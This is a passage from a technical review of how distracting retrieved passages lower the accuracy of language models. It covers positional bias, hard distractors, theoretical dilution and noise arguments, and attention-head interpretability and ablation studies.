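These experiments moved one gold passage around among irrelevant ones, but a real search may return several relevant passages or none, and the positions of distractors vary too. In *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) first confirmed that Qwen-2.5-7B was more accurate when the gold passage was near the beginning or end. They then moved a hard distractor around among weak ones and found the same pattern. The model's chance of attempting an answer was 36% to 44% with the hard distractor near either end, and 28% to 34% with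 it in the middle.

In one of the researchers' examples, the question is when the United States last hosted the Olympics. The reference answer is 2002, and the second passage in the prompt lists the 2002 Winter Games in Salt Lake City. The fifth passage covers only the Summer Games, which the country last hosted in Atlanta in 1996. The model answered 1996, but when the researchers moved the fifth passage to third place, it answered 2002. The passage with the correct answer also names several other years in which the country hosted the Games, so the model had many dates of the right type to choose from in either order.

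In a real ranking, relevant passages and hard distractors both tend to be near the top, so any order that puts the best-ranked passages in favourable positions helps both. Cuconasu and colleagues compared five ways of ordering the top five passages, including one designed to favour relevant passages and one designed to weaken distractors. None was significantly better than a random order. For Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy ranged only from 74.3% to 75.5%.

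Jin and colleagues had reported that putting the highest-ranked passages at both ends of the prompt helps, but they saw a consistent benefit only for long lists and almost none for short ones. The two results are compatible, because a model is less likely to overlook passages in the middle of a list when there are only five.

The 2025 study also estimates that vector retrievers return at least one hard distractor (a passage with a DE above 0.8) among the top ten passages for more than 60% of questions. A model may still answer correctly when such a passage is present, so the paper's conclusion that these passages lower accuracy for more than 60% of the questions is overstated. With five retrieved passages in random order, Qwen-2.5-7B answered 71% of the questions correctly.

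### Separating distraction from length

Some studies keep the amount of text roughly constant and change only its content. Cuconasu and colleagues did this in 2025 with prompts of five passages. When the gold passage came first and the other four were weak distractors, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 80.8%. Replacing the last weak distractor with a hard one lowered the score to 72.9%. Across all the arrangements they tested, such replacements lowered scores by 5 to 8 percentage points.

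Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *PRGB Benchmark*, varied how closely the irrelevant documents were related to the question. They used five irrelevant documents per question and replaced key facts with invented values so models could not answer from memory. At first, all five were about unrelated subjects. The researchers then replaced four with documents about subjects closely related to the one in the question. On the Chinese questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 95.3% to 83.9%, while that of the 72-billion-parameter version fell only from 95.6% to 94.2%. On the English questions, accuracy fell by 3.9 points for the smaller model and 1.5 points for the larger one.

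In one of their examples, the question is when Mozart performed the Turkish March. The gold document gives a date in 1786, and another document gives one in 1783 for a performance by the singer Bobby McFerrin. GPT-4o answered with McFerrin's date. The wrong date is for a different performer but the same piece of music, so it is more closely related to the question than the films in the harmless passage about Willie Nelson.

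Retrieved documents can also be far longer than 100 words. *MUDDLE* used 270 questions about reports, papers and manuals whose median length was 28 pages. The researchers added two or four whole documents, each 10 to 40 pages long. These were either related documents, which shared the source's topic, or random ones, which were the related documents of other questions. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers.

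| Model | Source only | 2 related | 2 random | 4 related | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

GPT-5 mini scored 3 to 4 points lower with related documents than with random ones, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance when the results for two and four added documents are combined (p = 0.016). The other two models showed no consistent difference. The researchers ran each test only once. The prompts with related documents were also longer, by about 11% with two added documents and 6% with four, which could account for part of such a small gap.

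These losses are much smaller than those in the 2024 experiments, which used older models and different distractors. A document on the same topic as a 28-page report may never mention a plausible wrong answer, whereas the *One Piece* passage contains one in its first sentence. The random documents barely affected GPT-5 mini, even though adding four of them roughly tripled the length of the prompt. But padding lowered accuracy for several models in the experiment by Du and colleagues, so the harm from length depends on the model and the task.

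### Small models

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reports much larger losses. Pandey first asked models questions without passages, then repeated them with retrieved text. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly from memory, it answered only 48.8% correctly when given passages from a vector search. The 1.5-billion-parameter version kept 36.0% of its correct answers. The retrieved text also helped the larger model answer some questions it had got wrong, but its overall accuracy fell by about three points.

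Even when a passage contained the correct answer, Qwen2.5-7B kept only 58.4% of its correct answers and the smaller model kept 43.0%. Pandey concludes that extra text harms models below 7 billion parameters, whatever its quality.

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. Pandey searched only about 2% of Wikipedia and selected passages by checking whether they contained the answer as a string of text. This found a match for 75.6% of the questions. Such a small sample probably doesn't contain real evidence for that many questions, so many of the matching passages may have mentioned the answer in an unrelated context. In the tests by Amiraz and colleagues, models with 3 billion parameters answered about 80% of questions correctly from real gold passages.

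Most of the errors also don't seem to come from distraction by a plausible wrong answer. When Qwen2.5-7B failed with a passage that contained the answer, 61% of its outputs had little in common with the passage and another 24% were refusals. The scoring required an exact match, which penalises a correct answer in a longer sentence. The study shows that retrieval can make a small model worse, but it gives little evidence of how often plausible wrong answers are the reason.

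### Distractors that contain a right answer

The opposite labelling error affects nearly all the experiments in this section. A passage that researchers label irrelevant may correctly answer the question. If the model gives that answer, the answer is marked wrong and the passage appears to have misled the model.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, the question is which American football team Robert Griffin III plays for, and the reference answer is "currently a free agent". He is listed as a Baltimore Ravens player in the Wikipedia passages, which are from a different date, so a model that answers "Baltimore Ravens" has read them correctly even though its answer doesn't match the reference.

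Different wording can cause the same problem. Jin and colleagues removed passages that contained the exact reference answer, which for the question about the wind in Nigeria is "Till September". BM25's first result, a passage about the Oron people of south-eastern Nigeria, says that the wet season lasts from around May to September and that the south-west winds bring heavy rain. This is close to a correct answer, but the passage doesn't contain the phrase "Till September", so Jin and colleagues kept it as a distractor and labelled it "Not Related".

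The stricter filter that Amiraz and colleagues used also removes passages that imply the reference answer, so it should catch most rewordings. It would not catch the Baltimore Ravens passage, which implies a different answer. That passage would also get a high DE, since a model that follows its instructions should answer from it.

Such passages are probably most common near the top of a ranking, because retrievers and rerankers are designed to find answers. Missed answers could therefore produce the same pattern as real distraction: higher DE at the top of the list, still higher DE after reranking, and more harm from stronger retrievers. They would also affect large models as much as small ones, so they may account for some of the 5.9 points that Llama-3.3-70B lost.

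Liu and colleagues say that only a small number of their distractors contain a reasonable answer, but they don't give a figure, so it is unclear how much this matters. They got similar results when they repeated their experiment on questions that annotators had marked as unambiguous, so reasonable answers in the distractors don't explain the effect of position. The same check on the passages that a reranker promotes would show how much of the apparent harm from those passages is real.

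## Why more rivals mean more errors: arguments from theory

In most of these experiments, both small recurrent networks and current language models became less accurate when the text contained more plausible wrong answers. Two simple calculations suggest that almost any system that scores candidate answers will behave this way. The calculations use made-up numbers and do not model any particular system.

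### Less confidence, same answer

Suppose the correct candidate's logit is higher than that of each of n rivals by the same margin, m. Softmax then gives the correct candidate a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + n·e^(−m))

With a margin of 3, this is 0.95 against one rival, 0.67 against ten and 0.51 against nineteen, about the number of wrong candidates in an average WikiHop question. Solving for the margin gives

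m = ln n + ln(p / (1 − p))

The probability therefore stays constant only if the margin grows with the logarithm of the number of rivals. A probability of 0.95 requires a margin of 2.9 against one rival and 5.9 against nineteen.

This effect, called dilution, lowers a reader's confidence but does not by itself cause errors, because the correct candidate still has the highest logit.

Dilution can do more harm inside a transformer, because an attention head averages its inputs instead of passing on only the one with the most weight. If "India" gets 51% of a head's weight and nineteen other countries share the rest, the head outputs a blend of all twenty. Later layers then have to recover "India" from that blend.

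### Noise turns rivals into errors

A reader's scores also depend on things that have nothing to do with the right answer, such as how many of the question's words happen to be near a candidate. We can treat these influences as noise. Suppose each candidate's score includes independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the correct candidate leads every rival by 2 on average. The chance that it has the highest score is

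P = ∫ φ(x − 2) · Φ(x)ⁿ dx

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(x) is the chance that a given rival scores below x. The correct candidate wins about 92% of the time against one rival, 67% against nine and 56% against nineteen.

More rivals cause more errors because the correct candidate has to outscore all of them, including the one with the largest random boost. Among nineteen rivals, that boost is about 1.84 on average, which nearly cancels the correct candidate's lead of 2. To outscore all nineteen 92% of the time, the correct candidate would need an average lead of about 3.5.

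With three rivals instead of nineteen, the same calculation gives 82%. Removing rivals could therefore raise a model's accuracy a great deal without improving its reading ability, which may account for part of BiDAF's gain on WikiHop when it received only the gold documents.

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, prove a related theorem about attention. They assume that one item in the prompt contains the evidence, that its score cannot exceed a fixed limit, and that N distractors have independent, normally distributed scores. They also assume that if the evidence gets less than a certain share of the attention, the model's accuracy is no higher than some base rate a₀. Its overall accuracy is then at most

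a₀ + (1 − a₀) · Φ(b/σ)ᴺ

where σ is the standard deviation of the distractors' scores and b is the evidence's maximum score plus a constant. As N grows, the second term shrinks to zero and only the base rate remains. To prevent this, the evidence's score must grow at least as fast as σ√(2 ln N).

That is slower than the ln n in the dilution formula because the proof considers only the highest-scoring distractor, although the others also take attention. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds up all the irrelevant scores and finds that the margin must grow with ln N.

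### Which rivals matter

Both calculations depend on how far the rivals trail the correct answer. A candidate that trails by 6 on average has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of scoring higher than the correct one. A hundred such candidates would cause an error in about 1 in 1,000 questions, whereas a single rival that trails by 2 on average causes an error in about 8% of questions.

Wrong answers mislead a model mainly when they are the type of answer the question expects. The simple reader that Weissenborn and colleagues built gives each candidate one score for matching the expected type and another for the question words near it, then adds the two. If the question asks for a country and the answer is "India", "Pakistan" gets the full type score and needs only some matching words nearby to compete, while "Arabian Sea" gets a much lower type score. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang,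 2026) found a similar gap in a Llama model's attention, where related passages scored 2 to 3 logits below the gold passage and meaningless filler scored 7 to 10 below it.

But type matters here only because it raises a candidate's score, and similar wording can do the same. A single rival that scores 0.2 below the correct answer does about as much harm as nineteen that score 2 below it. This may be why one AddSent sentence, with a fake answer surrounded by words from the question, could mislead models so often.

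Ghaffari and colleagues tested different kinds of rivals while keeping the length of the prompt fixed. They gave models 300 records, one of which contained the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 made no errors when the other records were unrelated, or when they covered the same subject but gave a different attribute. Its accuracy fell to 88.9% when the other records had the same format as the correct one but described different entities. GPT-4.1's fell from 100% to 96.7%, too small a drop to rule out chance. Records in the same format probably contain values of the right type, but they also share the correct record's wording, so the test does not show which of these similarities caused the errors.

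### Why attention spreads out in long inputs

An attention head may divide its weight among thousands of tokens, so many weak rivals can together take a large share. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that in a standard transformer with a fixed vocabulary, if a head attends to the whole input, every token's share of its weight must approach zero as the input grows. If δ is the difference between the head's highest and lowest logits, no token in an input of n tokens can receive more than e^δ / n of the weight, and δ has an upper limit that does not depend on n.

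The theorem does not show whether this happens at practical lengths. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in Gemma 2B as it processed about 4,000 tokens of computer code. The average was 5.69, which limits any token to about 7% of the weight. But the largest value was 14.78, at which the limit has no effect until the input reaches about 2.6 million tokens. So a few heads could still focus sharply on one fact in an ordinary prompt.

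They also trained a small network with one attention head on sets of up to 16 items. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten labels, and the network had to give the label of the item with the highest priority. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 70.1% with 512 and 12.4% with 16,384, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Dilution is probably not the only cause, because larger sets also have closer rivals. The two highest priorities differ by about 0.06 on average among 16 items and about 0.00006 among 16,384.

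One possible remedy is to lower the softmax temperature, the number that logits are divided by before softmax is applied. A lower temperature gives more weight to whichever item is ahead, so it can't correct an attention head that ranks the wrong item first. Veličković and colleagues adjusted the temperature based on how widely attention was spread, which raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items but only from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. Gao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature to 0.9 in a full language model, Llama-3.1-8B, reduced accuracy. They suggest that the model's other components had adapted to the original temperature during training.

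*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function called entmax, which gives a weight of exactly zero to tokens whose scores are far enough below the highest. A model could then read any number of clearly irrelevant tokens without diluting its attention. A rival with a score close to the highest would still receive some weight, so the method helps more with long inputs than with plausible wrong answers.

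Writing out intermediate reasoning may not help either. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) argues that the new tokens cannot restore much attention to the evidence unless one of them has already attended to it.

### Does judging relevance require three tokens at once?

Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, argue that recognising irrelevant text is inherently hard for transformers. In their example, Alice and Bob are running, Bob is exhausted, and the question is how Bob feels. To identify "exhausted" as relevant, a model must connect it to its subject, Bob, and to "Bob" and "feel" in the question. Relevance therefore depends on at least three tokens together, but attention compares only two at a time. They conclude that small models, including most retrievers, cannot filter out all irrelevant documents.

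The mathematics comes from Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*. They studied lists of N whole numbers. In the pair task, a model must decide for each number whether it and another number in the list add up to a multiple of some fixed number M. In the triple task, it must decide whether the number and two others do. A single small attention head can solve the pair task. For the triple task, they proved that a single attention layer must satisfy

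m · p · H > c · N / log log N

where m is now the length of the vectors each head uses, p is the number of bits per entry, H is the number of heads and c is an unspecified constant. The layer must therefore grow almost in proportion to the list.

In the proof, two people each hold half of the list. They can compute the layer's output together by exchanging a few subtotals for each head, which takes few bits if the layer is small. If a small layer could solve the triple task, they could use it to check whether two private lists of zeros and ones both have a one in the same position. By a known theorem, this check requires at least as many bits as each list has entries, so no such layer can exist. The proof does not rely on unproven assumptions about how long computations take.

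Liu and colleagues adapt the bound by multiplying the requirement by the number of bits needed to judge whether a token is relevant. Their theorem still covers only one layer, and real retrievers have more. In the main text of their 2026 paper, they state that deeper transformers face a similar limit, but in the appendix they call this a conjecture, as do Sanford and colleagues. Two layers are enough to solve the lists used in the one-layer proof, so a proof for deeper models would need harder cases.

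Language also probably doesn't contain triples as hard as those in the number task. In the example about Bob, one layer could connect "exhausted" to the nearby word "Bob", and the next could compare the result with the question. Sanford and colleagues show that small transformers can solve versions of the triple task in which two numbers are neighbours or all three are close together. They think language modelling probably does not require the general version.

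Even the one-layer limit may not affect a typical search, because the required size grows with the length of the text and many retrievers score passages of only about 100 words. A retriever based on BERT-base uses vectors of 768 numbers, or about 12,000 bits at 16 bits per number. The unknown constants rule out an exact comparison, but nothing suggests that a 100-word passage is too long for vectors of this size. Many retrievers have a more obvious weakness: they encode the question and the passage separately, so no attention layer can compare the words of one with those of the other.

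The argument is even weaker as an explanation of why large language models are misled. Liu and colleagues themselves say that a model the size of Llama-3-8B should in theory be able to solve the triple problem.

Their prediction that putting the question before the documents would help a language model judge relevance did succeed. Prompts usually put the question after the documents, so the model processes the documents before it reaches the question. With the question first, accuracy rose in 27 of 30 comparisons across six models and five datasets, including from 46.7% to 52.4% for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. But this change should also help if relevance depends only on pairs of tokens, so the result doesn't specifically support the argument about triples.

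### Testing the predictions

Under both the dilution and noise arguments, the first few strong rivals should do the most damage. In the noise calculation, nine rivals lower accuracy from 100% to 67%, and ten more lower it only to 56%. Gao and colleagues found this pattern when they replaced filler with related passages in prompts of 128,000 tokens. On Natural Questions, replacing the first tenth of the filler caused 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss, compared with the 10% expected if every passage did equal harm.

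Another of their experiments fits less well. They started with prompts of about 131,000 tokens and removed either related passages or random ones. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both cases until only about 47,000 tokens remained, although removing the related passages should help much more if strong rivals cause most of the errors. Random passages may compete more strongly than meaningless filler does, but the result also suggests that length itself lowers accuracy, an effect that neither calculation includes.

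*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that long prompts fail when their contents compete with the evidence, not because of their length. Its results come from one artificial retrieval task and mostly from models with at most 3 billion parameters. They show that the amount of attention on the evidence predicts errors, but not that low attention causes them.

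The assumption of independent noise may also overstate the harm from large numbers of rivals. If a reader misunderstands the question, the scores of all the wrong countries may rise together. If all the rivals share exactly the same noise, the correct candidate wins 92% of the time against nineteen rivals, the same rate as against one. Real readers probably fall between fully independent and fully shared noise.

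An experiment could test why more rivals mean more errors by adding wrong answers of the type the question asks for, one at a time, while keeping the prompt's length fixed and recording every candidate's score. Dilution alone would lower the correct answer's probability but leave it in first place. Independent noise in the scores would let different rivals overtake it on different questions. If the same rival overtook it regardless of what else was in the prompt, the number of rivals would matter less than whatever gave that rival its high score.

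## What happens inside the network

Researchers can't tell from a candidate answer's final score alone which parts of the text raised it. When a model's weights are public, they can trace the score back through the network, because they can read and change every number it computes.

### How to test an attention head

A transformer keeps a running vector for each position in the text. In every layer, the attention heads add vectors to it, and so does a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. At the last position, the model takes the dot product of the finished vector with a stored output vector for each token. The results are the logits. Since the finished vector is a sum, researchers can apply the same dot product to one head's part of it:

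contribution of head h to "Berlin" = oₕ · u, where oₕ = Σₚ αₚvₚ

Here u is the output vector for "Berlin", αₚ is the head's attention weight on position p, and vₚ is the information the head carries over from that position. The terms of the sum show how much of the head's support for "Berlin" comes from the question and how much from a distractor.

This is only an estimate, because a head can also affect the answer by changing the input to later layers. Researchers therefore test a head's effect by intervening on it. They can switch the head off by setting its output to zero, or block its attention to certain positions. A less disruptive method is to run the model with and without the distractor, then insert the head's output from the clean run into the distracted one. If this restores the correct answer, the change in that head's output was part of the cause of the error.

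### Any word in the context becomes more likely

Niu and colleagues placed a short text before simple factual questions and found that every model they tested gave higher probabilities to the words in that text, an effect they call contextual entrainment. It happened even with a single random word, such as "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes. The words typically started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, and these could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. A word that rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 is still very unlikely to be the model's answer, so entrainment matters most for words that were already plausible.

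To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B an on/off switch. They trained the switches to widen the correct answer's lead over the distracting word while turning off as few heads as possible. This turned off 36 heads for questions about capitals and between 30 and 110 (2.9% to 10.7% of the total) for other relations. The table shows average logits on capital questions not used in the search.

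| | Correct capital | Capital named in the added text | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 19.51 | 8.75 | 10.76 |
| Added text | 20.68 | 12.99 | 7.69 |
| Added text, 36 heads off | 21.21 | 8.01 | 13.20 |

The added text moved the wrong capital from an average of about 1,757th place among all tokens to about 38th, but the correct capital stayed in first place throughout. On facts that a model knows this well, entrainment reduces the correct answer's lead without causing an error. Switching off the heads reversed nearly all of the wrong capital's rise and lowered accuracy on arithmetic, spelling and translation tests by at most about three points.

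### A fact about another country can help

The table also shows that naming a wrong capital unexpectedly raised the correct capital's logit by 1.17. Kukreja and colleagues found the same effect in *The Intrusion Pathway* when they put different texts before "The capital of Germany is".

| Added text | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
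| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

A distractor with a wrong answer of the right type can raise the correct answer's score while shrinking its lead over the wrong answer, and the model's choice depends on that lead. Judged only by the numbers above, such a distractor is helpful and a remark about computers is harmful. The sentence about France probably serves as a worked example showing that the next word should be a city, which helps "Berlin" along with other cities. "Paris" benefits too, and gains more because it is in the text. In the data from Niu and colleagues, the wrong capital gained 4.24 and the correct one gained 1.17, so the lead shrank.

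Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, measured the lead for 19 relations, with prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". In 76% of their 2,280 test prompts, Llama-3.1-8B favoured the correct answer without the added fact, and adding the fact cut that answer's lead by at least 0.5. The cut averaged 3.86 in those cases. The other 24% include prompts where the fact did little harm or where the model was already wrong without it.

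Larger models seem to handle such facts better. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested an older family of models, Cerebras-GPT. In the smallest, with 111 million parameters, a related fact raised the wrong answer's logit by 7.06 and the correct answer's by only 1.35. In the largest, with 13 billion, the increases were 3.90 and 3.34, so the wrong answer gained on the correct one by only about 0.6. The increase for random words grew with model size, from 0.82 in the smallest model to 1.97 in the largest, but that was still only about half the increase for a wrong answer in a related sentence.

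In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) measured how whole sentences in a prompt affect the answers models give. They put a sentence such as "Paris is part of France" before questions such as which country Tokyo is in. Across six models, average accuracy fell from 74.1% to 55.9%. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only to continue text, fell from 79.4% to 44.7%. The version further trained to follow instructions lost only 6.2 points, and the instruction-trained Mistral model gained 0.6.

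A rival answer may not be the only reason for these losses. The instruction-tuned Gemma model still lost 27.6 points when the added text was its own earlier answer to the same question. Some models may have done worse just because a sentence was added before the question.

Liu and Chu also found that larger models were slightly less likely to repeat a true sentence from the prompt, but slightly more likely to repeat a false statement about the subject of the question. In a study of Cerebras-GPT, the tendency to repeat such false statements fell fourfold with model size, but that study measured only the next word.

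### How unrelated text weakens the correct answer

Entrainment explains why "Computers" gains probability, but not why the logit of "Berlin" falls. Kukreja and colleagues traced the effect in five base models, using short unrelated sentences and paragraphs of about 100 tokens.

1. **The subject's information survives.** At the word "Germany", the feed-forward networks add information associated with Germany. This signal was practically unchanged when an unrelated sentence came first. The networks also add associations to "Computers", although the question has nothing to do with computers.
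2. **Some heads copy the unrelated words forward.** The researchers replaced the information a head read at one position with that of another word, while keeping its attention weights fixed. The head's output shifted towards the new word. Copying weakened but did not stop when the prompt contained no repeated phrase to trigger it.
3. **The heads that read answers mostly ignore the unrelated words.** These heads attend strongly to "Berlin" in a sentence that gives Germany's capital, but hardly at all to a sentence about computers.
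4. **Other heads give the correct answer less support.** Kukreja and colleagues call these intrusion heads. They selected the heads that attended most to the unrelated text while contributing less to the correct answer than before.

Splitting each intrusion head's contribution by position shows that, in four of the five models, most of the added support for the distracting words came from the unrelated text. That text directly removed almost no support from the correct answer, "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" fell because the question's words and final position contributed less to it.

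The natural explanation, dilution of attention, doesn't fit Llama-3.1-8B well. The intrusion heads' attention to a short unrelated sentence rose by 0.09, but 0.08 of this was taken from the marker at the start of the text, which contains no information about Germany. The words expressing the relation lost only 0.01. The largest loss of support was at the final position of the prompt, so the information there had probably changed before it reached these heads.

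In another experiment, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads in the middle third of the network with outputs from a clean run, which typically restored 41% to 90% of the correct answer's lost logit. When they only blocked those heads' attention from the final position to the unrelated text, the logit rose by at most 0.17. This also suggests that most of the harm reaches these heads indirectly.

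*Back to the Question* (2026) found something similar with distracting images in a model that reads both text and images. Preventing the prompt's text from attending to the distracting images corrected 47% of the answers that those images had made wrong. Preventing only the position that produces the answer from attending to them corrected 3%.

The intrusion heads are part of the cause, but their share varies by model. With short unrelated sentences, restoring the clean outputs of 20 such heads recovered 93% of the drop in the correct answer's logit in GPT-2 XL, 58% in Pythia, 24% in Llama and 18% in Mistral. Restoring 20 random heads recovered 2% to 5%. In the fifth model, Qwen2.5-7B, these sentences had raised the correct answer's logit on average, so there was no loss to recover.

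### Attention to answers of the right type

The attention heads that read answers provide the most direct evidence on answer type. Experiments such as AddSent had always combined a wrong answer of the right type with wording from the question. Kukreja and colleagues separated the two. For a question about Germany's capital, they compared a wrong city in a sentence about capitals, a wrong city in a sentence about something else, and a word that is not a city in a sentence about capitals.

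Correct answers in a matching sentence received between 0.194 and 0.273 of these heads' attention, depending on the model, while unrelated filler received 0.008 to 0.012. A wrong answer of the right type, such as "Madrid" when the question asks for a city, attracted strong attention even when the sentence around it didn't express the relation in the question.

The researchers selected heads that attended to correct answers and not to unrelated text, which partly explains the contrast with filler. The selection does not explain the result for wrong cities, because wrong cities were not used to choose the heads. But the experiment measured attention, and did not show that attending to "Madrid" makes a model answer "Madrid". Lee and colleagues report that a reasoning model attends more to distractors when it answers incorrectly, which is also a correlation.

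*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) provides causal evidence that models can select items by type. The researchers gave Llama-70B a list and asked it to find the fruit. At the end of the prompt, certain attention heads attended to the one fruit in the list. Each head computes a query vector, which determines what it attends to. When the researchers copied these vectors into a prompt that asked for the vehicle in a different list, the heads' attention moved from the vehicle to a fruit in that list.

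The model then chose the fruit 86% of the time. The same heads worked for professions 84% of the time, for landmarks in a given country 58%, and for nationalities 50%. They almost never worked for rhymes (4%), so they seem to select by meaning. With seven other items in the list, the success rate was still close to 80%.

A head that tests for countries would skip the Arabian Sea in the gardens question but select both India and Pakistan, so the model needs other information to choose between them. However, lists are much simpler than retrieved passages. The transplant also worked poorly when the question came before the list. In that case, the model seems to mark each item as a match or not while reading it. This may be one reason putting the question first helped language models in the tests by Liu, Lin and Liu.

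Other heads select text by its wording. *HeadMem* (2026) found that heads that retrieve information from long prompts look up the question's words in the text. In Llama, these heads directed 9.0% of a question word's attention to the positions just after its earlier occurrences, compared with 0.4% in other heads. Switching off 16 of these heads lowered the model's score on a retrieval test from 82.5 to 54.4, while switching off random sets of heads typically lowered it to 79.3. The retrieval heads also missed evidence that shared no words with the question.

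A hard negative can attract both kinds of head, but none of these studies measured how much each kind contributes to wrong answers.

### Wrong answers that the text never mentions

Irrelevant text can also mislead a model into a wrong answer of the right type, such as a language, when the text contains no answer of that type. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3 the prompt "The original language of A Secret was", and it answered "French". When they put "Honda Civic, produced by Honda" before the prompt, which mentions neither Japan nor any language, it answered "Japanese".

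Cheng and colleagues propose that the model works out the kind of answer required, here a language, and combines it with some feature of the context, here Honda's home country. They checked 500 answers that had entered a model's top three only after irrelevant text was added. Of these, 84.4% were of the required kind, 81.6% reflected a feature of the added text, and 71.0% met both conditions. Many of these answers never reached first place, so the percentages are not shares of all errors. The added text changed 38.3% of the answers given by the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 but lowered its accuracy only from 47.2% to 43.1%.

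The intermediate layers show a similar order of events. Converting the running vector at the last position into logits before the final layer shows which word the model would produce at that stage. In one example, the top word was "languages" in the middle layers, then "English", and changed to "Japanese" only in the last layer. On average, answers based on the question and answers based on the added text competed mainly between layers 17 and 24.

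To test this, Cheng and colleagues took 1,000 cases where the added text had determined the answer and blocked attention to that text in layers 17 and 24. In 465 of them, the model switched to an answer based on the question. The probability of the answer based on the added text fell by 12.4 points on average, compared with 4.5 points when they did the same in two random layers. The new answer was not always correct, because the model could also be wrong without the added text.

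These errors were about as common in Llama-3's 70-billion-parameter version. They also mean that counting the wrong answers a text mentions can understate the risk. An article about Karachi that never names Pakistan might still lead a model to answer "Pakistan".

### Switching heads off as a remedy

If a few heads cause much of the harm, switching them off might make a model more reliable without retraining. Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each relation. Using a separate set for each relation would be impractical for a system that receives all kinds of questions. Zheng and Shi found that the sets overlap. They searched across all 19 relations at once and selected 80 heads, 75 of which had also appeared in searches on single relations.

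Switching off those 80 heads restored an average of 146% of the lead that the added fact had removed, and barely affected ordinary questions. If the model had just ignored the added fact, the figure would have been 100%, so the excess suggests that the model now avoids words from the context.

*EXCISE* tested this directly on medical exam questions. When an added sentence hinted at a wrong option, switching off heads chosen in a similar way raised accuracy from 40.8% to 58.8%. When the sentence hinted at the correct option, the same change lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 32.9%. Blocking all attention to the sentence gave about 65% in both cases, as expected if the model ignores it. A system that answers from retrieved passages shouldn't avoid whatever they suggest, since they often contain the answer.

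Reducing entrainment does not guarantee many more correct answers. In the models that Liu and Chu tested, a sentence's presence in the prompt made each of its tokens about 7.5 times as likely, on average. Switching off 2% to 4% of the attention heads reduced this to about three times, but raised accuracy with a distracting fact only from 60.7% to 64.5%. Without a distracting fact, accuracy was 77.5%, and switching off the heads lowered it by 2.3 points.

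*Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) adjusts attention heads to attend more to relevant text. Adjusting up to 20 heads raised exact match above its original 59.4%, but adjusting more gave worse results than adjusting 20. The extra attention was shifted mainly from the marker at the start of the text. Attention to irrelevant text did not fall, and it could rise if the adjustment was too strong.

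Kukreja and colleagues tried a narrower remedy. They selected about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1% of all heads, excluding any that also retrieve useful evidence. They blocked the selected heads' attention from the final position to the context but left the heads otherwise active, so they could still attend to the question. None of the 20 strongest intrusion heads in Llama was among the 36 that Niu and colleagues had found for capitals.

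This recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors across four tasks, two in mathematics and two in reading. On HotpotQA, it recovered 48.5%. For PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, the paper gives 63.3% in one table and 45.3% in another. Blocking 20 heads, including some that retrieve evidence, recovered an average of only 30.5%.

The HotpotQA results are less consistent than the average suggests. The table shows exact match, in percent, with the gold paragraphs always present.

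| Model | No distractors | 4 distractors | 4 distractors, heads blocked | 8 distractors | 8 distractors, heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68 | 44 | 44 | 18 | 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 72 | 40 | 42 | 24 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72 | 50 | 46 | 22 | 52 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 42 | 32 | 36 | 18 | 38 |

Blocking the heads recovered more than half of the loss in every model with eight distractors, but almost none with four, where Qwen did slightly worse. With the heads blocked, all four models also scored higher with eight distractors than with four, which is hard to explain except by chance. The samples may have been very small. Every score without blocking is an even number, as it would be with 50 questions, and a score from 50 questions has a margin of error of up to 14 points.

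It is also unclear why blocking the heads sometimes helps. Kukreja and colleagues used simple facts to find the heads. On those facts, unrelated text lowered Llama's logit for the correct answer by 1.45 to 1.88 on average, and blocking the ten heads raised it by only 0.009 to 0.015. The large gains on HotpotQA therefore probably don't come from restoring lost support for the correct answer. Blocking the heads may instead weaken support for wrong answers in the other paragraphs, but the researchers did not test this.

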